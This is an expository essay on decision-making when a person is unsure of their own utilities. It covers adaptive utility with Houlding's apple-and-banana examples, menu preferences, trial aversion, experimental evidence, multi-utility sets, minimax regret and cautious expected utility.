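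Houlding's main example is a shopper who has eaten many apples but no bananas and will choose one fruit on each of $n$ days. An apple is worth 1. A banana is worth 0 to this shopper with probability $p$ and 2 otherwise, and the shopper will learn which after one bite.

If the shopper starts with a banana and dislikes it, they get nothing that day and $n-1$ from apples afterwards. If they like it, they eat bananas every day and get $2n$. Eating only apples gives $n$. Starting with a banana is therefore better when

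$$p(n-1)+2(1-p)n>n, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With a single choice, the shopper goes by the mean utility and picks a banana only if $p$ is below one half. If $p$ is 0.8, a banana has a mean utility of only 0.4, but starting with one is worthwhile when there are more than four choices. With four choices, starting with a banana gives an average total of 4, the same as choosing only apples. With five, it gives 5.2 on average, compared with 5 for apples alone, and with ten it gives 11.2, compared with 10.

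The shopper should try the banana on the first day or not at all. If $m$ days remain, trying it adds $m(1-p)-p$ to the expected total, so the gain shrinks with every day of delay. With ten days in total and $p = 0.8$, the gain is 1.2 on the first day but only 0.2 once five days remain. Houlding shows more generally that information cannot become more valuable by arriving later in the sequence, because fewer choices remain for it to improve.

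As $n$ grows, $n/(n+1)$ approaches 1, so a shopper with enough days ahead should try anything they are not certain to dislike. This holds only if later days count as much as the first. If each day counts for a fixed fraction as much as the day before and $p$ is 0.8, trying the banana is not worthwhile when that fraction is below 0.75, however long the sequence is.

A single banana can also give the wrong impression, for example if it is unripe. In another version of the example, a banana is worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise, and the shopper's impression of any one banana is right 70% of the time. With three choices, starting with a banana gives 3.02 on average, barely more than the 3 from apples alone. If impressions were always right, it would give 3.3. After a good first impression, the shopper should eat a second banana. If that one is disappointing, the shopper should go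 back to apples, because the two impressions cancel out.

Cyert and DeGroot suggest an even weaker signal, in which a person notices only whether an experience was better or worse than expected. Houlding applies this to a manager who doesn't know how much they will mind working with an unreliable machine. The loss from keeping it is between 0.25 and 0.71 per period, with an average of 0.514. The loss from replacing it is 1.5 in the first of three periods, 1 in the second or 0.5 in the third, and replacement removes all further losses. The manager does better to keep the machine for one period before deciding. If the experience is worse than expected, the average loss per period rises to 0.61 and the manager should replace the machine. If it is better, the average falls to 0.41 and the manager should keep it. This plan has an expected loss of a little over 1.42, compared with 1.5 for replacing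 the machine immediately and 1.54 for keeping it for all three periods. A manager who relied only on the initial average would therefore replace it immediately.

Uncertainty about tastes also affects the value of learning facts about the world. Suppose one of two closed boxes contains an apple and the other a banana. For someone who knows which fruit they like, with a utility of 1 for that fruit and 0 for the other, learning what each box contains raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1. For someone who thinks they are equally likely to prefer either fruit, the same information is worth nothing. But greater certainty about tastes doesn't always make facts more valuable, since a person who becomes sure that they like both fruits equally gains nothing from knowing which is in which box. Houlding uses examples like these to show that there is no simple relationship between certainty about tastes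 and the value of facts.

### When the choice does not affect what a person learns

The shopper learns how much they like bananas by choosing one. In other cases, people will learn about their tastes whatever they choose, and Houlding disagrees with Cyert and DeGroot about whether this learning should affect people's choices today.

In a passage that Houlding quotes, Cyert and DeGroot write that a decision maker facing two choices "must take possible changes in utility into account" when making the first, even if that choice has no effect on what they will learn. They add that the best first choice will differ from the one in traditional theory. Houlding calls this a mistake. A person's current beliefs already equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later, so Houlding concludes that the person should choose as if no information were coming.

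Who is right depends on whether the first choice affects the second. For two choices, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[u_1(d_1)]+\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{d_2\in D(d_1)}\mathbb{E}[u_2(d_1,d_2)\mid z]\Big]$$

where $D(d_1)$ is the set of options still open after the first choice. Suppose the first choice has no effect on those options, on their utilities or on the information $z$. The second term is then the same for every first choice, so the person should pick whatever has the highest expected utility now. Houlding is right about these cases. For example, the shopper with five days ahead and $p$ at 0.8 should normally start with a banana. But if a colleague is going to give them a slice of banana that evening, they will know their taste by the second day anyway, so they should buy an apple.

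Houlding's conclusion fails when the first choice closes off options. Suppose a traveller has to choose between trip x, which has a utility of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and trip y, which has a utility of 0.5. The traveller can book either trip today, or give up 0.1 in utility to keep both open until tomorrow. Booking either trip today has an expected utility of 0.5.

Waiting is better if the traveller will discover overnight how much they would like x. Half the time they will take x and get 1, and otherwise they will take y and get 0.5. The average is 0.75, or 0.65 after subtracting 0.1 for waiting. Without that discovery, waiting yields only 0.4. The overnight discovery therefore changes today's best choice from booking to waiting, even though today's choice has no effect on what the traveller will learn.

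Houlding's point about beliefs applies here too. The traveller's mean utility for x tomorrow will be either 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, the same as today. But the better of x and y tomorrow will have a utility of 0.75 on average, and only a traveller who has kept both options open can choose it. The gain of 0.25 is the value of perfect information, so waiting is worthwhile whenever it reduces utility by less than that. If waiting reduces utility by 0.1, it is still worthwhile as long as the overnight discovery is misleading less than 30% of the time.

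Cyert and DeGroot's claim is too strong, because the best first choice is often the same as the traditional one, though it can differ. Houlding's method for solving sequences of choices needs no correction. It lets the available options depend on earlier choices, so waiting would be the traveller's best choice under it.

### What a preference for flexibility reveals

If the traveller pays to keep both trips open, an observer can infer that they are unsure which one they will want. In 1979 David Kreps turned this inference into a theorem about preferences among menus, which are sets of options to choose from later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate it with a person choosing the menu for a dinner several months away. Someone who knows what they will want values a menu only for its best dish, so they like a menu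 of fish and pasta no more than a menu with only the dish they prefer. Someone who strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to either dish alone must think they might want either one.

Kreps proved that if preferences among menus meet some mild conditions, including that a longer menu is never worse, the person chooses as if they valued a menu $x$ at

$$V(x)=\sum_s \max_{b\in x} U(b,s)$$

Each $s$ is a taste the person might have when choosing a dish, and $U(b,s)$ is the utility of dish $b$ under that taste. The list of possible tastes is derived from the person's choices among menus, so nobody has to supply it in advance.

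Several lists of tastes can fit the same choices. Dekel and colleagues imagine a person who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one and is indifferent between menus of the same length. With three dishes, the following two lists both produce exactly those preferences, though they have no taste in common.

| Dish | First list: taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Second list: taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
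|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Dekel and colleagues solve this by allowing menus to contain lotteries. Suppose a menu offers dish A or an even chance of B and C, and we consider adding an even chance of A and B. Under the first list, the menu already has something at least as good for every taste, so the addition is useless and the menu is still worth 5. Under the second list, a person with taste 5 would choose the new lottery, which raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. We can therefore tell which list is right by whether the person wants the addition. Dekel and colleagues prove that if every possible future taste follows expected utility, preferences among menus of lotteries determine an essentially unique list of tastes.

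They also drop the condition that a longer menu is never worse. People may want fewer options because they expect to be tempted, because a commitment would help them deal with others, or because long menus are tiring to think about. The theorem still identifies the list and separates the future tastes for which the person wants flexibility from those for which they want commitment.

These results don't give a utility density, because menu choices reveal only the product of a taste's probability and the size of its utility differences. In the travel example, the traveller thinks x is equally likely to be 0.5 better or 0.5 worse than y. A second traveller thinks there is a one in five chance that x is 1.25 better and a four in five chance that it is 0.3125 worse. Both are indifferent between booking x and booking y, and would pay up to 0.25 to keep the options open. An observer can't distinguish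 a small chance of loving x from a larger chance of liking it moderately, unless something else fixes how utilities under one taste compare with utilities under another.

In the models of Kreps and of Dekel and colleagues, the person learns their taste without having to do anything, but in some more recent models they learn by trying things. In Cooke (2017), *Preference discovery and experimentation*, a person chooses something to consume now together with a menu for later, and learns the utility of a thing by consuming it. Someone might eat a banana today, even though they expect to enjoy an apple more, because they will face the same choice tomorrow. This reveals that they are unsure of their tastes. Cooke shows that such experiments, like a demand for flexibility, partly identify the possible tastes. In Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016), *Learning the Krepsian State*, a person who has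 consumed two things learns which they prefer, but may remain unsure about everything else.

### Trial aversion

Some people stick to what they know even when trying something new would probably pay. Houlding and Coolen introduce the term "trial aversion" for a reluctance to choose things whose utility is very uncertain. In Houlding's formal definition, θ is a number, and a person is trial averse toward an outcome $r$ if

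$$u(r\mid \mathbb{E}[\theta])>\mathbb{E}[u(r\mid\theta)]$$

That is, the utility of the outcome in the average state of mind is higher than its average utility across states of mind. This is the usual definition of risk aversion, with state of mind in place of money.

Houlding illustrates the definition with a shopper for whom θ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The shopper prefers apples if θ is 1, is indifferent if it is 2, and prefers bananas if it is 3. An apple always has utility 1. The table gives three possible formulas for the utility of a banana.

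| Utility of a banana | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | Mean | Houlding's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(θ/2) + 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.90 | Trial averse |
| θ − 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Trial neutral |
| e^θ − e² + 1 | −3.67 | 1 | 13.70 | 3.68 | Trial seeking |

If they have only one choice to make, the trial-averse shopper should take the apple and the trial-seeking shopper should take the banana, even though both have an average state of mind of 2, which means indifference.

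This definition is weak because the numbers attached to states of mind are only labels. If we renumber the states in the first row as 0.31, 1 and 1.41, the utility of a banana equals θ, its value in the average state is 0.90, and the shopper becomes trial neutral, though their preferences haven't changed. It makes sense to ask whether a utility curve bends as money increases because money has a natural unit, which states of mind generally lack.

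The shopper in the first row also has no special dislike of uncertainty. They turn down the banana because its mean utility is 0.90, and they would also turn down a familiar fruit worth 0.90. With two choices to make, they should try the banana first, because one bite would settle their taste and the expected total is 2.04, compared with 2 for choosing the apple both times. Someone who chose an apple worth 1 over a banana equally likely to be worth 0 or 2.2 really would be averse to trying things, but they would also violate expected utility, since the banana's mean is 1.1.

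Trial aversion may still be useful as a description of behaviour. Houlding suggests that it explains why companies give out free samples and why people stay loyal to familiar brands, and guesses that it increases with age. But Houlding notes that people often order dishes they have never tasted, so trial aversion is far from universal.

### Evidence from shoppers and experiments

Among studies of real purchases, Houlding discusses Erdem and Keane's the most. They analysed three years of liquid detergent sales to 3,000 American households and compared two models of shoppers who learn about brands from use and advertisements. In one, shoppers buy whatever seems best at the moment, while in the other they also consider how a purchase will help them choose later. The second model fitted the data slightly better. Erdem and Keane also estimated that shoppers were averse to uncertainty about a brand,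 which discouraged them from trying unfamiliar ones.

However, Erdem and Keane's shoppers know their own tastes and are unsure only about the detergents. For example, they know how much they care about stains but not how well a brand removes them. Houlding makes the same point about a study by Crawford and Shum, in which the uncertainty is about how well anti-ulcer drugs work for a patient. Both studies are evidence that people learn from experience, and Erdem and Keane's is weak evidence that people plan for that learning, but neither shows that people discover their preferences.

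Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, ran an experiment with artificial tastes. They gave 646 people online a budget to spend on bread and ten imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Participants earned points for what they bought and received money for their points. Each unit of bread was worth 65 points. The value of each fruit was a random number between 50 and 80, different for each participant, and participants started with only a rough guess at it. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value, but each fruit was available in only some rounds.

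By the end, 50.2% of the participants with 20 rounds had tried every fruit, compared with 15.9% of those with 10. Participants with larger budgets also tried more fruits. Participants were less likely to have tried fruits that appeared rarely, had low starting guesses or competed with others that looked good. These results fit the theory, in which trying something is worth more when there will be more chances to use what one learns. Contrary to the theory, participants with 20 rounds ahead tried fewer of the available fruits in the first round than those with 10, though they had more to gain from learning early. In 21% of choices, participants also made the plain mistake of taking a fruit they had tried when they knew another available one was worth more.

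Participants often reversed earlier choices at first, but did so less later. Delaney and colleagues warn against treating this stability as a sign that people have learned what they like, because someone who stops trying new things will also choose consistently. By the end, about a third of participants had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. The proportion was about one in eight under a broader definition of which fruits were worth trying that allows for the value of learning.

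Participants also became too pessimistic about the fruits. Suppose two fruits are both worth 70, and a participant's guesses are 80 and 60. The first looks better than bread, so the participant tries it and corrects the guess to 70. The second looks worse than bread, so the participant never tries it and still believes it is worth 60. The average guess was right at the start and is now 5 too low. The same thing can happen to someone who plans perfectly. With three days and $p$ at 0.8, the shopper should never try a banana, and one such shopper in five will miss a fruit they would have loved.

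Because the researchers assigned the values, the experiment can show how people explore when they don't know their tastes, but not whether they are unsure of their tastes for real goods. *Preference Learning in Consecutive Experimental Auctions* describes a test with real food. Participants in four successive auctions bid for candy bars, mangos and irradiated meat. Earlier studies had found surprisingly high bids for new foods, and the test was meant to show whether the novelty of the auction or of the food caused them. The food's novelty seemed to be the main cause, as if people were paying extra to find out whether they liked it. Adaptive utility predicts such a premium. For the shopper with ten days ahead and $p$ at 0.8, the first banana has a mean utility of 0.4, but the information from eating it is worth another 1.8.

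In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had participants choose 50 times among four styles of music, listening to a one-minute track after each choice and rating how much they enjoyed it. One group chose among familiar styles such as pop and classical, and the other among traditional music from four continents. The researchers fitted models in which listeners learn how much they like each style on average. Participants chose a style other than the one with the highest predicted enjoyment 61.5% of the time with unfamiliar music and 44.7% of the time with familiar music. People who scored higher on openness, a personality trait, explored more.

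The music study is closer to the theory than the detergent study is, since the listeners were learning how much they enjoyed the music itself. But in the best-fitting model, people explore partly at random, less and less over time, whereas the shopper in Houlding's example tries a banana only when the calculation favours it. Some choices that look like exploration may also come from a wish for variety, which the researchers allowed for by letting enjoyment of a style fall with repetition.

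### Do people discover their tastes or change them?

That fall in enjoyment is a problem for adaptive utility, which treats tastes as fixed. People get tired of things they eat every day, and they come to like coffee or opera after finding them unpleasant. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that in many psychological models, people have no stable underlying preferences to discover.

Choices alone often can't show whether a person is discovering a fixed taste or the taste is changing. Someone who enjoys their first banana and dislikes their fifth may have grown tired of bananas, or may have been lucky with the first one. A break from bananas should restore the taste if they have grown tired of it, but should make no difference if they are discovering a fixed taste. Discovery should also make their choices more consistent as evidence accumulates. In the experiment with imaginary fruits, early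 reversals became rarer, which fits discovery, but Delaney and colleagues had fixed the values in advance. In the music experiment, average enjoyment was lower in the second half, although participants were exploring less by then, whereas a model of discovery alone would predict higher enjoyment.

The theory can accommodate some change in tastes, and a taste that is likely to change soon is worth less effort to discover. Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and, if the shopper likes their first banana, there is a 10% chance before each later day that they lose the taste for good. If they lose it, they waste one day on a banana worth 0 and then return to apples. Starting with a banana is now worthwhile with six or more choices instead of five or more. If the chance of losing the taste is above 20%, starting with a banana isn't worthwhile for any number of choices.

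Tastes that change because of the trial are harder to accommodate. Suppose someone who has no interest in gambling expects that after a month of it, they would assign a utility of 2 to an evening at the casino and 1 to an evening at home. If the month would reveal a taste they already have, they have a reason to start, just as the shopper has a reason to try a banana. If it would create the taste, they may reasonably want to avoid becoming someone who has it. The choices and the utilities after the month are the same in both cases, so an analyst who treats the later utility function as the true one will recommend gambling in both, but is justified only in the first.

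## The view that uncertain utilities call for sets and caution, not densities

If a person would come to enjoy gambling only by gambling, they may have no fixed taste for an analyst to estimate, so it is unclear what a utility density would describe. Some decision theorists therefore keep a set of utility functions that the person might have, without assigning them probabilities. An adviser may do the same when they lack data. A doctor with no earlier patients to learn from, for example, can often name plausible utilities for H but would only be guessing at their probabilities. Without probabilities, the doctor needs another way to choose when the utility functions favor different options.

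### Preferences with gaps

The least controversial rule ranks one act above another only if all the utility functions agree. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of functions and $\succsim$ means "at least as good as", then

$$A \succsim B \iff EU_u(A)\ge EU_u(B)\ \text{ for every } u\in\mathcal{U}$$

For the patient whose utility for H might be 0.9 or 0.5, an operation with a 95% chance of success therefore ranks above living with H, but one with a 75% chance ranks neither above nor below it.

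A gap of this kind differs from indifference. If the patient were indifferent between surgery and H, any improvement in surgery would make it the better choice. Raising surgery's chance of success from 75% to 80% improves it, but H is still better if valued at 0.9 and still worse if valued at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person torn between the army and the priesthood, for whom a slightly higher army salary does not settle the choice.

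In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that even when a person's preferences have gaps, a single utility function can give A a higher expected utility than B whenever the person prefers A to B. But the function also ranks pairs that the person does not. A function with H at 0.7 ranks surgery above H, though this patient has no such preference. A set of functions avoids the problem by representing each gap as a pair that the functions rank differently.

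In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out which preferences a set of utility functions can represent. Their theorem, as Leonetti (2022) explains in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, drops Completeness and keeps the rest of the standard theory. Some set of utility functions represents a person's preferences by the unanimity rule exactly when every gamble is at least as good as itself and the preferences are continuous and obey Transitivity and Independence. Continuity here means that if each gamble in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the gambles that the two sequences approach.

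The original theorem covers prizes such as sums of money between two limits. Leonetti considers gambles that each have finitely many possible prizes, and proves that the result holds if all the prizes can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. If there are too many prizes to list this way, some preferences meet similar conditions but no set of utility functions represents them.

The theorem doesn't identify a unique set. Changing the zero or unit of any one function, or including a weighted average of functions already in the set, leaves every preference unchanged. The set in which H is worth 0.9 or 0.5 therefore represents the same preferences as the set in which H can have any value from 0.5 to 0.9. The patient's preferences don't show which of these values is more likely. But because each function can be rescaled separately, the unanimity rule works without a common scale.

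The theorem also leaves open why the functions disagree. Leonetti's examples include people unsure of their future tastes, buyers weighing a car's price against its safety, and public decisions in which each function belongs to a different person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about the single-person case. Some hold that there is always a fact about which option the person prefers, even if nobody can find it out. On that view, a density makes sense and the person can maximise expected expected utility. Others hold that the preference is vague, that the options cannot be compared, or that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

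### Three acts and three recommendations

Whatever the explanation, the patient eventually has to choose. Suppose a person has three options and two possible utility functions, $u_1$ with probability 0.8 and $u_2$ with probability 0.2. Both functions assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The regret of an option under a utility function is how far it falls short of the best option under that function.

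| Act | Utility under $u_1$ | Utility under $u_2$ | Expected expected utility | Lowest utility | Regret under $u_1$ | Regret under $u_2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.74** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.6** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** |

Act A has the highest expected expected utility. The worst-case rule selects B, because its lowest utility is higher than that of any other act. Minimax regret selects C, because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other act. Neither cautious rule uses the probabilities, so the results would still be B and C if $u_2$ had a probability of one in a million.

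Some philosophers would narrow the options without forcing a choice. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any act that is best under at least one of the utility functions. Here it permits A and B. Aumann suggested permitting any act that no single other act beats under every function, which allows all three.

C is an odd recommendation, because no probabilities for $u_1$ and $u_2$ would make it the best act. If $u_1$ has probability $q$, the expected expected utilities are $0.1+0.8q$ for A, 0.6 for B and $0.4+0.3q$ for C. C beats B only if $q$ is above 0.67, and beats A only if $q$ is below 0.6. A person who can randomise can also do better than C whichever function is right. A 36% chance of A and a 64% chance of B has a utility of 0.708 under $u_1$ and 0.42 under $u_2$, compared with 0.7 and 0.4 for C.

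A defender of minimax regret can reply that the rule should consider such lotteries too. The rule would then choose A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise, which has a regret of 0.1875 under both functions. This answers the objection to C, but the person would have to settle a serious decision by chance.

Minimax regret also depends on which options are available. If A is withdrawn, C is the best remaining act under $u_1$, so B's largest regret falls to 0.1. C's largest regret is still 0.2, because B is better by that much under $u_2$. The rule now picks B over C, although it had already rejected A. The worst-case rule and expected expected utility give each act a value that doesn't depend on the other acts, so withdrawing a rejected act never changes which act they select.

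### Using regret to choose questions

Craig Boutilier and co-workers use minimax regret mainly for interviews, where the set of utility functions shrinks with each answer. The regret that the best available recommendation could still cause is

$$MMR(\mathcal{U})=\min_{a}\ \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ \max_{a'}\big[EU_u(a')-EU_u(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the recommended act and $a'$ is the act that would be best if $u$ were the client's utility function. Wang and Boutilier choose standard gamble questions to reduce this number quickly.

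Suppose the doctor knows only that the utility of H is somewhere between 0 and 1. Surgery, at 0.75, could be worse than living with H by up to 0.25, and living with H could be worse than surgery by up to 0.75. The doctor would recommend surgery because its largest possible regret is smaller. If the doctor first asks about the gamble at 0.75, either answer reduces the largest regret to zero. Asking at 0.9 guarantees only that it falls to 0.15, because a patient who accepts that gamble might still value H at 0.9. Asking at 0.5 guarantees no improvement, since a patient who refuses could value H anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The best question is therefore the one at 0.75, which the value of information also selected with a flat density.

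The two methods differ more about when to stop asking questions. If experience with similar patients suggests that only 1% value H above 0.75, learning the patient's utility for H is worth at most 0.0025, so an adviser with a density would recommend surgery immediately. The largest possible regret is still 0.25, and an adviser who wants to reduce it has to ask the patient.

The extra questions give the client a stronger guarantee. Chajewska and colleagues stopped their simulated interviews when the expected loss was small, and with the looser threshold one woman still lost 0.28. An adviser who stops only when the largest regret is below 0.05 knows that no client in the remaining set can lose more than that. The guarantee holds only if all the client's answers are correct.

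### Robust optimisation over utility curves

In decisions about money, the set may contain infinitely many utility curves. Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage showed in 2015 how to apply the worst-case rule to such sets. They include every curve that fits what the analyst knows about the client, for example that the client prefers more money to less, dislikes risk and has chosen one particular gamble over another. They then find the act with the best worst case across those curves. This approach is now called preference robust optimisation.

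The calculation is manageable because each piece of knowledge can be written as a linear inequality. For a list of possible sums of money, a utility curve is a list of numbers, one for each sum, and an act's expected utility is a weighted sum of those numbers. "More is better" means the numbers rise along the list, and aversion to risk means each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. A stated preference for one gamble over another means its expected utility is at least as large. Finding the least favourable curve is then a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly even for long lists.

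Suppose a risk-averse client has a utility of 0 for $0 and 1 for $100. Risk aversion implies that $50 has a utility of at least 0.5. If the client also says they would take an 80% chance of $100 over $50 for certain, then $50 has a utility of at most 0.8. Now suppose the choice is between $50 for certain and a 70% chance of $100. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 under every utility curve, while the utility of $50 could be as low as 0.5, so the gamble is better under the worst-case rule.

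This result is surprising for a cautious rule. The gamble's utility is fixed only because the scale fixes the utilities of $0 and $100, so all the doubt about the client's attitude to risk counts against the sure sum. Armbruster and Delage also consider a version that compares acts by their certain equivalents, the sure sums that the client would find equally good. The certain equivalent of $50 is $50 under any curve. If the curve is two straight lines meeting at $50, the certain equivalent of the gamble ranges from $43.75 to $70, depending on the utility of $50. Its worst case is below $50, so this version recommends the sure sum.

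### Cautious expected utility

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, use the lowest certain equivalent to describe how people actually choose. In their theory, a person has a set $W$ of utility curves over money, all of which rise with the amount. The person values a gamble $p$ at

$$V(p)=\inf_{v\in W} c(p,v), \qquad c(p,v)=v^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[v]\big)$$

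where $c(p,v)$ is the certain equivalent of $p$ under the curve $v$. For example, someone may feel that an even chance of $0 or $10,000 is worth somewhere between $3,500 and $4,500. Asked what they would pay for it, they say $3,500. Because this rule compares sums of money, it needs no common utility scale.

The theory's main purpose is to explain the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour options without risk. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of 95 participants preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. More than half of the participants made that choice but also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so Independence requires anyone who prefers the 3,000 option in the first pair to prefer it in the second.

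Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce this pattern with two utility curves, $u_1(x)=-e^{-0.0002x}$ and $u_2(x)=x^{0.8}$. The table gives the certain equivalents.

| Option | Under $u_1$ | Under $u_2$ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | **3,000** |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | **535** |

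Someone with either curve alone would be consistent. Under $u_1$ they would take the 3,000 in the first choice and the 25% chance in the second, and under $u_2$ they would choose the 4,000 gamble both times. The cautious person values each gamble with whichever curve gives the lower value, which is $u_1$ for the 80% gamble and $u_2$ for both gambles in the second choice. The sure 3,000 has the same value under both curves, so in the first choice caution lowers only the value of the gamble. The cautious person therefore takes the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 4,000 gamble in the second. Averaging the two curves could not produce this pattern, because the average is a single utility function, and choices based on it satisfy Independence.

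The theory replaces Independence with a weaker condition called negative certainty independence. If a person likes a gamble at least as much as a sure sum, mixing each with the same chance of a third gamble must not make them prefer the mixture that contains the sure sum. A person who prefers the sure sum at first may switch to the gamble once both are mixed. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that complete, transitive and continuous preferences that favour more money fit their formula exactly when they meet this condition.

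They also connect the formula to preferences with gaps. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, and that whenever those preferences fail to rank a gamble at least as high as a sure sum, the person takes the sum. Exactly one way of filling in all the gaps fits this habit, and it follows the cautious formula with the same set of utility curves. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell this person from one who never had any gaps, so the certainty effect would not prove that people are unsure of their utilities. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) extend the idea in their Cautious Utility model, which covers the certainty effect and other departures from expected utility.

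### What experiments have found

When Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2015, many experiments had found fewer violations of expected utility when neither option was certain. In one from 1989, the violation rate fell from about 50% to about 32%. But nobody had tested negative certainty independence thoroughly. The condition restricts only people who first choose the gamble over the sure sum, and most experiments used sure sums that the majority would prefer, so few participants could have violated it.

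Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, set out to include both kinds of choice. They offered students a choice between $20 for certain and one of 45 gambles over $10, $20 and $30, with the gambles spread evenly across the possible probabilities. They then offered the same pairs again, but mixed a chance of getting $10 into both options. In the main version, which 118 students took, those who first chose the sure $20 reversed their preference in 15% of the mixed choices, while those who first chose the gamble reversed it in 39%.

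The theory permits the first kind of reversal and forbids the second. Two thirds of the reversals were forbidden ones, and 81% of the students were more prone to these than to the permitted kind. The result was much the same when a gamble with a 90% chance of $20 replaced the certain $20, so certainty itself seems to have mattered little. The certainty effect is known to be weaker when little money is at stake, which might explain why permitted reversals were rare here but would not explain why forbidden ones were common.

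Mistakes can produce reversals too. Dividing all the chances of winning by four makes two options more alike, so people make more mistakes in choosing between them. Suppose someone obeys expected utility and prefers the safer option both times, but mistakenly picks the riskier one 20% of the time in the first choice and 40% in the second. If the mistakes are independent, this person will show the certainty effect 32% of the time and its opposite only 12%. Jain and Nielsen allowed for mistakes by comparing questions on which the students were equally divided, and even then the forbidden reversals were more common.

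Asking people to state values avoids much of this problem, because random errors in the values tend to cancel out. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence, in an online experiment with 900 participants, that people systematically favour the riskier option more once the probabilities are scaled down. Noise may therefore explain part of the classic result.

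Results also depend on the numbers researchers choose. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, note that a third of earlier experiments on scaled-down probabilities copied Kahneman and Tversky's. They asked 2,102 people for valuations at 20 combinations of probabilities. The usual effects appeared near the classic values. Across much of the range, however, scaling down the probabilities made people only modestly more willing to take risks, and the change in Allais's original example made them less willing, the opposite of what he predicted. That change replaces a chance of winning the sure amount, which both options share, with the same chance of winning nothing.

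Participants also liked mixtures of a sure sum and a gamble, which cautious expected utility rules out in this experiment. Under that theory, a person who finds $27 exactly as good as a gamble must find any mixture of the two equally good. The theory also predicts that the scaling and replacement effects will be equal, but they had opposite signs. McGranaghan and colleagues conclude that the theory does not fit, though neither do the other leading alternatives to expected utility. Individuals varied widely, and the most common pattern accounted for only 15% of observations.

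These experiments count against cautious expected utility as a general description of behaviour. They don't settle whether an adviser should be cautious about a client's unknown utilities, since people may choose in ways they would not defend.

### Arbitrary priors and far-fetched utility functions

The best argument for using a set is that a density can contain information the analyst doesn't have. Suppose the client with the exponential utility curve could have any risk aversion coefficient from 0 to 0.08, so that the utility of $50 is between 0.5 and 0.982. An analyst who knows nothing more might spread probability evenly over the utilities, which gives a mean of 0.741, or evenly over the coefficients, which gives a mean of 0.831. In the earlier choice between $50 for certain and an 80% chance of $100, the gamble is better under the first density and the $50 is better under the second,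 though both densities were meant to express ignorance. The set of possible curves is the same whether the analyst describes it by utilities or by coefficients.

This argument is weaker when the analyst has evidence. A prior learned from other patients' answers is not arbitrary in the same way, even if a sample of 51 leaves it imprecise. In the three-act example, the analyst doesn't need a precise prior, since A is the best choice whenever $u_1$ has a probability above 0.625. If the probability is 0.8, choosing B instead loses 0.14 in expected expected utility.

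Choosing which functions belong in the set can be just as arbitrary as choosing a prior, and the cautious rules are very sensitive to that choice. Suppose the analyst adds a third utility function with a probability of one in a thousand, under which B is worth 0 and the other two acts are worth 0.5. The worst-case rule switches from B to C. Expected expected utility changes by less than 0.001 for every act and still ranks A highest. Minimax regret still picks C, but if the added function instead made C worth 0 and the other acts 0.35, C's largest regret would rise to 0.35 and the rule would pick B. An analyst can exclude functions that are too improbable to matter, but only by making the kind of likelihood judgement that the set was supposed to avoid.

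Caution can also make a person's plans inconsistent. Suppose act D is the mirror image of A, worth 0.1 under $u_1$ and 0.9 under $u_2$. The worst-case rule values each act at 0.1 but a coin toss between them at 0.5, because the toss has that utility under either function. This violates independence, which requires a person who is indifferent between A and D to be indifferent between either act and the toss. The cautious person would toss the coin and, if it selected A, want to toss it again. Cautious expected utility has a similar problem. A person offered a 25% chance to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000 would plan to take the gamble, because that plan is worth 535 and the alternative 530. If the opportunity arose, they would take the 3,000 instead.

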